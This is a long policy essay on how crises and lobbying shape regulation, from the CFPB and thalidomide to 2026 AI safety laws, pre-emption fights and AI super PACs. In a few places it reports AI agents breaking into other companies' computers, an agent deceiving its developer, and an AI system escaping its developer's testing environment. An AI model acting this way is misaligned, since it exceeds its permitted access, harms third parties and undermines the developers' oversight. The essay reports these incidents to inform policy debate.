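In February 2025, acting director Russell Vought told the consumer bureau's roughly 1,700 employees to stop work (PYMNTS, *CFPB Lays Off Dozens of Employees as Headquarters Remains Closed*). The administration then tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff, but courts stopped it. In June 2026, an appeals court blocked a revised plan to cut about two-thirds of the staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The bureau and its union later agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a new director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

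The administration also stopped asking the Federal Reserve for the bureau's money. In September 2026, a federal judge in Oregon ordered it to request the funding; two other judges had made similar decisions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). President Trump's nominee for director is Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One and a former deputy director of the bureau. A Senate committee approved him 13 to 11 along party lines (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). In December, business groups were still urging the full Senate to confirm him (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

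Court orders have kept the bureau open, but Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought's Exit* reports that its enforcement has largely stopped and that it has dropped dozens of cases. Judges could enforce the bureau's legal duties and separate funding, but they can't easily order an unwilling director to look for wrongdoing.

The bureau's critics also have a case. In *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (2026), Vought said that the bureau had exceeded its legal powers and should depend on Congress for its budget, as most agencies do. He cited an estimate by White House economists that it had cost consumers between $237 billion and $369 billion since 2011. *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) credits the bureau with returning $21 billion to consumers. Both figures come from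 parties to the dispute, and the second leaves out any abuses that the bureau deterred. But the argument about accountability doesn't depend on either figure. It also applies to AI, since a regulator whose funding politicians can't cut is harder for voters to correct.

### Finance Watch and public money for a counter-lobby

European legislators had a similar problem after the crash, because almost everyone who explained finance to them worked for a bank. In 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament from several parties publicly asked for an expert group to provide another view. Finance Watch opened in Brussels the following year, headed by a former banker and funded by foundations and the European Union.

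It had about a dozen staff. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated in 2014 that the financial industry employed at least 1,700 lobbyists in Brussels and spent more than €120 million a year on lobbying, about 30 times as much as unions, consumer groups and other non-profits combined.

The results were mixed. In 2014 the EU adopted limits on commodity speculation, which Finance Watch and anti-poverty groups had supported. But the European Commission withdrew a proposal to separate large banks' riskiest trading from their ordinary business, and a planned tax on financial transactions stalled. In *Civil Society and Financial Regulation* (2018), the political scientist Lisa Kastner compared reforms on both sides of the Atlantic and argued that groups with little money could gain influence when public attention was high and they had allies inside government. Case studies like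 hers can't show how much Finance Watch added to what angry voters would have achieved anyway.

Safety advocates could propose a similar body for AI. Its experts would be available to explain clauses to legislators. It would depend on public grants rather than AI companies, so governments would need to fund it for several years at a time and keep officials from choosing its conclusions.

### Which disasters change the law

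People remember disasters that led to new laws more readily than those that didn't, so a list of famous reforms exaggerates what a crisis can do. The political scientist Thomas Birkland reduced this problem in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing whole classes of events, including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. It also had to affect an identifiable place or group and become known to the public and officials at about the same time.

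Congress discussed how to prevent damage more after earthquakes than after hurricanes. Birkland attributes this to an organised community of earthquake scientists and engineers, who came to hearings with proposals. No comparable group lobbied for preventing hurricane damage, and legislators mostly discussed relief payments. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power fought each other to a stalemate.

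Two oil spills show how much the response to a crisis can depend on whether legislation is ready. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for well over a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 killed 11 workers and released far more oil. The House passed a drilling safety bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The administration reorganised the agency that oversaw drilling and later tightened its rules, but Congress passed no comparable safety law. Readiness wasn't the only difference, since the parties were further apart by 2010 and Gulf states depended on oil jobs.

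The American drug law of 1962 is a clearer success. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but by June 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened it. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused for more than a year to approve thalidomide, a sedative. Thousands of babies in other countries had been born with severe deformities after their mothers took it. By October, Congress had unanimously passed a law that made companies prove their drugs effective before selling them.

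Few of thalidomide's victims were American, because Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market. The United States changed its law largely because of a near miss. Photographs, a named official and a bill already before Congress were enough to make a danger abroad feel close.

The AI break-ins of 2026 fit Birkland's definition less well. Companies knew about them before the public did, and few people could name a victim. A similar break-in that shut down a hospital would have a much stronger effect.

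### Laws made in a hurry

The 1962 law also shows that a reform may only loosely address the disaster that prompted it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not by itself have kept it off the market. Kelsey had blocked it under the older safety law. Kefauver had first attacked high drug prices, but the final bill left out his main proposals on prices. In 1973, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and concluded that the law had harmed patients more than it helped them. His critics reply that many of the missing drugs would have been useless.

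Having a proposal ready doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that Congress responded to the Enron accounting scandal with measures that policy entrepreneurs had wanted for years. Research available at the time gave little reason to think some of them would work. The Volcker Rule can be criticized on similar grounds. Banks earned only about 3 percent of their revenue from separate proprietary trading desks, and bad mortgages did far more to cause the crash.

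A toy safety law is a closer precedent for AI audits. After large recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Mattel, which had recalled millions of toys, got permission to use its own laboratories. Some small toymakers could not afford the testing, and Congress had to loosen the law in 2011. If legislators passed an AI audit law in the week after an accident, they could also burden small developers more than large ones, particularly if they copied a large developer's internal procedures.

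### GM crops and nuclear power

Writers on AI activism often ask whether protest has ever stopped a profitable technology, and their main examples are genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear power. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, and Europe still grows only about 100,000 hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. One supporter of AI protest makes an informed guess that activism accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the influence on the European moratorium, and 10 to 30 percent of the influence on Germany's decision to give up nuclear power.

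The campaigns against GM food in Europe and nuclear power in Germany both gained from a crisis. The British government admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, shortly before American GM soya arrived in Europe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it damaged trust in officials who said that food was safe. In Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the lives of nuclear plants in 2010, but reversed course within days of the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. The German anti-nuclear movement was already decades old by then.

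A critic of the comparison objects that governments never saw GM crops or nuclear power as essential to competing with other countries, as they do AI. This is partly right, but nuclear power did matter to energy security, and German utilities stood to lose billions of euros. The critic's more serious objection is that activists who mobilise the public without a sound scientific case can win rules that do harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany replaced its lost nuclear power mostly with fossil fuels, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

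AI safety advocates who imitate these campaigns should therefore copy their patience and organisation but not their demands. A movement that opposed AI in general might block a useful medical system while a more dangerous model stayed on sale.

### What AI advocates would need before an incident

Different accidents call for different bills. If an AI agent broke into hospital computers, legislators might want incident reports and limits on what agents can access. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, they would look at pre-release testing. Advocates could draft both bills now and ask independent experts to find flaws in them while there is still time to fix them. When an accident happens, advocates should be able to explain how their bill would have prevented or limited it, and they should say so if it wouldn't have.

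The Volcker Rule shows the risk of leaving the main definitions for later. Congress could put the reporting deadline, the penalty and the first threshold for covered models into the law itself. Fixed numbers will become outdated as AI changes, so an agency would need the power to revise them. To discourage delay, Congress could also write a default that applies if the agency misses a deadline for writing rules. It did this in 1984, when it banned certain kinds of land disposal of hazardous waste unless regulators set treatment standards by a given date, which gave companies a reason to want the standards finished.

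Allies need to agree on their limits as well as their demands. An industry lobbyist may offer to accept incident reporting if Congress overrides every state AI law. Unions, parents' groups and AI safety groups might answer differently, and they should find that out before an accident happens. The tobacco advocates who fell out over the 1997 deal had never settled what they would give up.

Staffing for the rule-writing is cheaper than it looks. If advocates wanted to match all 418 of the industry contacts in Krawiec's logs, and each took two days, they would need 836 days, or about four years of work for one person. At $200,000 a year for a qualified expert, that would cost roughly $760,000, far less than the election groups spend. The banks surely prepared for much longer, and agencies might not grant advocates so many meetings. But money alone doesn't explain why reformers had only a handful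 of meetings. A donor could set aside funds for this work before a bill passes, since interest tends to fade afterwards.

The government has to prepare too. Auditors can't be trained overnight once a law passes, and an agency without engineers will have to rely on the companies' explanations. Public laboratories could practise testing frontier models now, and officials could rehearse who would take charge after a serious incident. These steps would be useful even if no new law passed.

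### The objection to waiting for harm

Planning around a disaster can look ghoulish, because a group that expects to win only after people are hurt stands to gain when they are. It might exaggerate an accident's causes, push grieving families in front of cameras, or neglect a small fix that would make its large bill seem less urgent. The worst harms that safety advocates fear might also allow no recovery and leave no Congress to act.

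Advocates can reply that preparing for harm is different from wanting it. Engineers improve building codes between earthquakes, and nobody thinks they want another earthquake. Thalidomide also shows that a near miss can be enough to prompt regulation, so advocates have good reason to publicise dangers that someone caught in time.

That reply works only for groups that keep trying to prevent the accident. They would have to tell a company about a dangerous fault at once, even if a quiet repair removed their best argument for a law. A group that withheld the warning to help its bill pass would deserve the accusation. Groups would also have to support modest rules that could pass now, even though an accident might later make stronger ones possible.

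## The AI record in lawmaking: state laws, federal pre-emption and Europe

Legislators in California, New York and Congress took up AI safety bills without waiting for a disaster. In 2025 and 2026, advocates stopped every attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. They also won safety laws in California and New York, but only after giving up their strictest demands.

### California's first bill

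State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action backed it. The version that legislators passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Few if any models had reached that size.

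Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year. Pillsbury, a law firm, put the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 percent for later violations.

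The technology industry lobbied intensely to defeat the bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). OpenAI was among the opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Both chambers passed the bill anyway in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large model doing something basic would face strict rules. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

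### What California gave up to get a law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's highest court. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a response to the report.

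The table compares the vetoed bill with two stages of its successor, SB 53. The details of SB 53 come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), and its analysis of the September text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10^26 operations; company revenue above $100 million | The same, but revenue above $500 million |
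| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published explanation | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has it | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can update the coverage | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The attorney general | Only the legislature |
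| Maximum fine | 10 to 30 percent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing power. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's full duties.

Legislators made the September cuts to answer opponents' concerns. They had already postponed the audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, but they cut them anyway. They also shortened the list of incidents that a developer must report. The July list included any loss of control over a model that damaged property, but by September the loss of control had to kill or injure someone. The state might therefore receive no report of an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, unless the agent had also deceived its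 developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 still does more than the companies' voluntary promises did. A large developer has to publish its safety plan and follow it, and may not make misleading statements about its compliance. It can still weaken the plan, but it has to publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general without losing their jobs.

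Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. He had complained that the first bill ignored smaller models, but the second used the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for even richer companies. A charitable reading is that a crude threshold matters less when a law mostly requires companies to publish information. Alternatively, he or the people lobbying him may have objected more to the strength of SB 1047's duties than to its threshold.

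SB 53 had other advantages. The expert report met the governor's demand for evidence, and Anthropic supported the bill alongside unions, civil society groups and AI safety groups. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups offered to drop their opposition in return for amendments. Since all of this changed at once, nobody can tell which change led the governor to sign. The experts recommended outside assessment, but that did not keep the audits in the bill.

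### OpenAI's subpoenas

While legislators were finishing SB 53, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. In that case it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice).

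Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and for documents about SB 53. He accused the company of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that several groups had begun to oppose the restructuring soon after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

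Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about funding, because a group that files a brief can expect the other side to ask about its interests. It is much less convincing for documents about a state safety bill, which had little bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

Critics of the tobacco industry had used the same power, the subpoena, to get companies' files. A small group spends far more to answer a subpoena than a large company spends to send one. Encode had three full-time employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, another of the groups, said that insurers had refused to cover it because of the subpoena. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but a small group may well consider the legal fees when deciding whether to sponsor the next bill.

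### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Their version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

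Technology companies and investors then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can demand changes to a bill before signing it, and Hochul wanted one much closer to SB 53. She signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban on risky releases and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. She also weakened the reporting duties, though the bill kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's 15 days. The legislators gained a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

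In each state, a large majority of legislators voted for a strong bill and one official weakened or stopped it. This made the industry's task easier, because an AI company that loses in a state legislature can put all its effort into one governor, whereas the Tobacco Institute found it hard to lobby thousands of town councils at once. Advocates who plan a state campaign around legislators' votes may therefore be unprepared for the harder task of winning the governor's support.

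### Congress rejects pre-emption twice

Industry opponents could avoid these state fights if Congress overrode state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. He argued that state rules would impede the market's growth, while more than 260 state legislators called the ban "reckless" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

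The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exemptions for artists and some child-safety laws. Critics said companies could still use the ban to challenge those laws. About a day later, Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Democrats in seeking to remove the whole provision. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

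Senators disliked pre-emption less than that count suggests. The compromise had already collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. A day or two earlier, a shorter ban seemed to have a real chance of passing.

House Republican leaders tried again in November to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump supported them, and wrote that China would catch up unless one federal standard replaced "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the idea a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter, a policy adviser at a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that pre-emption had nothing to do with defence. Negotiators left the measure out of the final bill in December.

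Both times, supporters attached pre-emption to a bill that Congress badly wanted to pass, because pre-emption was unlikely to pass alone. This brought it close to becoming law without much debate, but also made it easy to abandon, because senators who wanted tax cuts or military pay could drop the AI clause and keep everything else.

### An executive order and its effects

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy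 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists these steps and the replies of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who argued throughout that only Congress can pre-empt state laws.

He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may still lead a state to change one. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits gave Governor Jared Polis another argument for changing the original law, but they were not the only cause. He had wanted changes since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed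 it.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The next attempt offered safety rules in exchange for pre-emption. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her to act. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

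Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft bill, under which developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, but the office's wording suggests that federal duties would replace them.

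Almost nobody except its sponsors liked the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic leader, said it left out too many issues and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating". Yet some industry groups also opposed it, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict duties on companies.

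Trahan faced much of the pressure at home. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Common Cause Massachusetts, a disability law centre and local progressive groups sent her a letter asking her to reconsider. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress on 16 June to oppose the freeze.

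Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from adding duties for developers only in risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called the bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

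The rewrite answered most allies' complaints but not the one closest to frontier safety. Children's groups no longer had much to lose from the bill, but the state laws it was most likely to pre-empt were those on catastrophic risk. In return, safety advocates would have made a substantial gain, the independent audits that California had dropped. Whether that was a good trade depends on how fast the risks change, because only Congress could fix the auditing rules if they proved inadequate a year later.

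In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors argued that developers needed one clear standard instead of fifty. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, also pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill still didn't move quickly, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

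### Who opposed pre-emption

State officials were probably the most important opponents, because members of Congress from both parties had to listen to them. A Republican senator could not dismiss the governor of his own state as easily as a safety group funded by a technology donor. Besides the legislators who wrote letters, 40 attorneys general objected to the first ban in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove it.

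Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media gave concrete examples of harm. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths spoke against overriding state laws that might help other families. Unions, including the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, lobbied to protect state rules on automation and workplace surveillance, and performers' groups defended laws against AI copies of performers.

Religious and social conservatives argued against federal pre-emption to Republicans who would not have met with a union lobbyist. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, published polls showing that voters disliked pre-emption. The American Principles Project, also conservative, argued that pre-emption would shield technology companies from laws protecting children. AI safety groups paid for advertisements and supplied analysis, but they were only one part of the opposition and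 seldom the most visible.

The alliance fits the earlier findings that varied coalitions do best on prominent issues and that groups unite more easily against a proposal than for one. However, such varied opponents may have joined because pre-emption was unpopular.

### Three federal bills in December 2026

Democrats won the House in the November midterms, and the debate changed within weeks. On 19 November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Two stronger bills followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three. None would override stronger state laws.

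| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards |

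The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues regard its timetable as its biggest problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A legislator risks very little by introducing a strong bill, so these three show what politicians now think is safe to propose, not what Congress will pass. None of them can pass without Republican votes, and only one Republican has signed on. The executive branch has moved faster. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a requirement that California's legislators had given up a year earlier. A future president could drop it much more easily than a law.

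### Europe: a code that survived and rules that slipped

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, so safety advocates there began with a law already in place. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the act.

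Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large developers got their own workshops with the drafters, while everyone else had much less chance to speak. The drafters had a practical reason to meet the developers, who would have to implement the code, but the separate meetings also gave those companies more influence over its wording.

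The final code of July 2025 kept a duty to let outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying it went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. As written, the act is much stronger than SB 53.

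Advocates did worse on the act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education, which were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and more than 100 civil society organisations objected. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

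Companies had a fair argument for the delay, because the technical standards they needed to comply were late. A shorter delay tied to the standards might have met that need. Like the Clinton administration's workplace injury rules, the delayed rules were easier to attack because companies had not yet begun to comply. Colorado also replaced its AI law before the original took effect.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

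In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, a step no legislature had considered. According to Claims Journal, they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

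Those laws let a judge order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, which suits cases about harm that hasn't happened yet. The plaintiffs still have to show they have lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that the resources a group spends to counter a practice can count as such a loss.

The harder task will be persuading a judge to halt an industry while Congress and the state legislature are debating how to regulate it. Companies will say that elected officials should make that choice, as oil companies have argued in the climate cases. They can also point out that an order against five American developers wouldn't bind a Chinese one. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the most useful result may be documents about what the companies knew. A quick dismissal would give the companies a ruling to cite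 against later suits.

### Why blocking was easier than passing

Supporters of pre-emption failed to pass a federal law in 2025 and again in 2026, despite the president's help and much more money than safety advocates had. Advocates have not passed a federal safety law either. Both failures fit the advantage Baumgartner and colleagues found for defenders of existing law. In California and New York, where one party held the governorship and both chambers, advocates could pass something, but industry opponents still had one good place to stop or weaken it.

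Federalism is a rival explanation. Many state officials would defend their powers against the federal government on any subject, and the 98 Republican legislators who signed the June 2026 letter may not have cared about frontier models at all. The response to the Obernolte–Trahan draft supports this view. Earlier bans put nothing in place of state laws, but state legislators opposed this draft even though it included federal safety duties.

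Party conflict explains some of what federalism doesn't. Democrats were reluctant to hand AI policy to a Trump administration that wanted light rules, and after June they had reason to hope for a better bill from a House they controlled. Trahan moved to floor pre-emption about two weeks after the midterms. But party conflict can't explain why Republican governors opposed a Republican president's bill, or why Republican leaders failed to get pre-emption through a Congress their party controlled.

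These explanations imply different outcomes in 2027. If status quo advantage matters most, the three new safety bills will probably stall as the pre-emption bills did, and the White House will decide more than Congress. If party control matters most, the House will probably pass one of the bills and the Senate or the president will stop it. If federalism held the alliance together, advocates will lose many of its members by asking for a strong federal regulator. For example, a Republican legislator in Arkansas who fought federal pre-emption of his state's AI laws has no obvious reason to want government evaluators inside AI companies.

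## The AI record in elections: the super PAC contest of 2026

Many members of Congress who will vote on the three federal safety bills won their seats in November 2026, in the first election in which AI donors spent heavily. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network wanted light regulation, and its main rival wanted stronger safeguards.

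### The crypto industry's method

The model for this spending was Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who support rules the industry dislikes, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the banking committee.

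Both candidates lost. Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat, and Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". The next year, Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar), although President Trump wanted it too.

Intimidating legislators can be cheap. If a network spends $10 million to defeat one senator, and 20 others then drop their support for a bill, it has spent $500,000 for each of the 20 and needs to spend nothing more until somebody defies it. But this works only if legislators believe the money caused the defeat, so these networks have good reason to advertise their win rates.

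A group can raise its win rate by backing likely winners. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that forecasts gave 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning. Money spent on likely winners may still buy influence, since a winner may remember who helped, and donors seem to get meetings with more senior officials.

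### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It has one super PAC that supports Republicans, American Mission, and one that supports Democrats, Think Big.

In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. But Americans for Financial Reform found only $75.1 million in the main super PAC's federal filings through March. The announced total probably included pledges and money for the affiliated non-profit, which doesn't appear in those filings.

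Public First has three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan, and a non-profit, Public First Action. The non-profit said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Smaller groups also joined the safety side, including Guardrails Alliance, which has support from technology workers, and You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds.

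Super PACs on the safety side had outspent their opponents by late June, with nearly $28 million compared with $22 million for Leading the Future and similar groups, according to a count by Transformer cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Leading the Future still had more cash, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that its main super PAC received no new donations between July and September and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. An aide to another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving.

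Public First Action has unnamed donors, and some of Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal payments, announced on 12 February and 21 July 2026. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the group could not use either gift to help or hurt a candidate at any level of government.

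Anthropic's February announcement (2026) did not mention this condition. It said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) instead described the gift as money for candidates. A spokesman for the group had told CNBC about the restriction by early July, before the second gift, so Anthropic did not invent it for the later announcement. Outsiders still have only the company's and the group's word for when it began.

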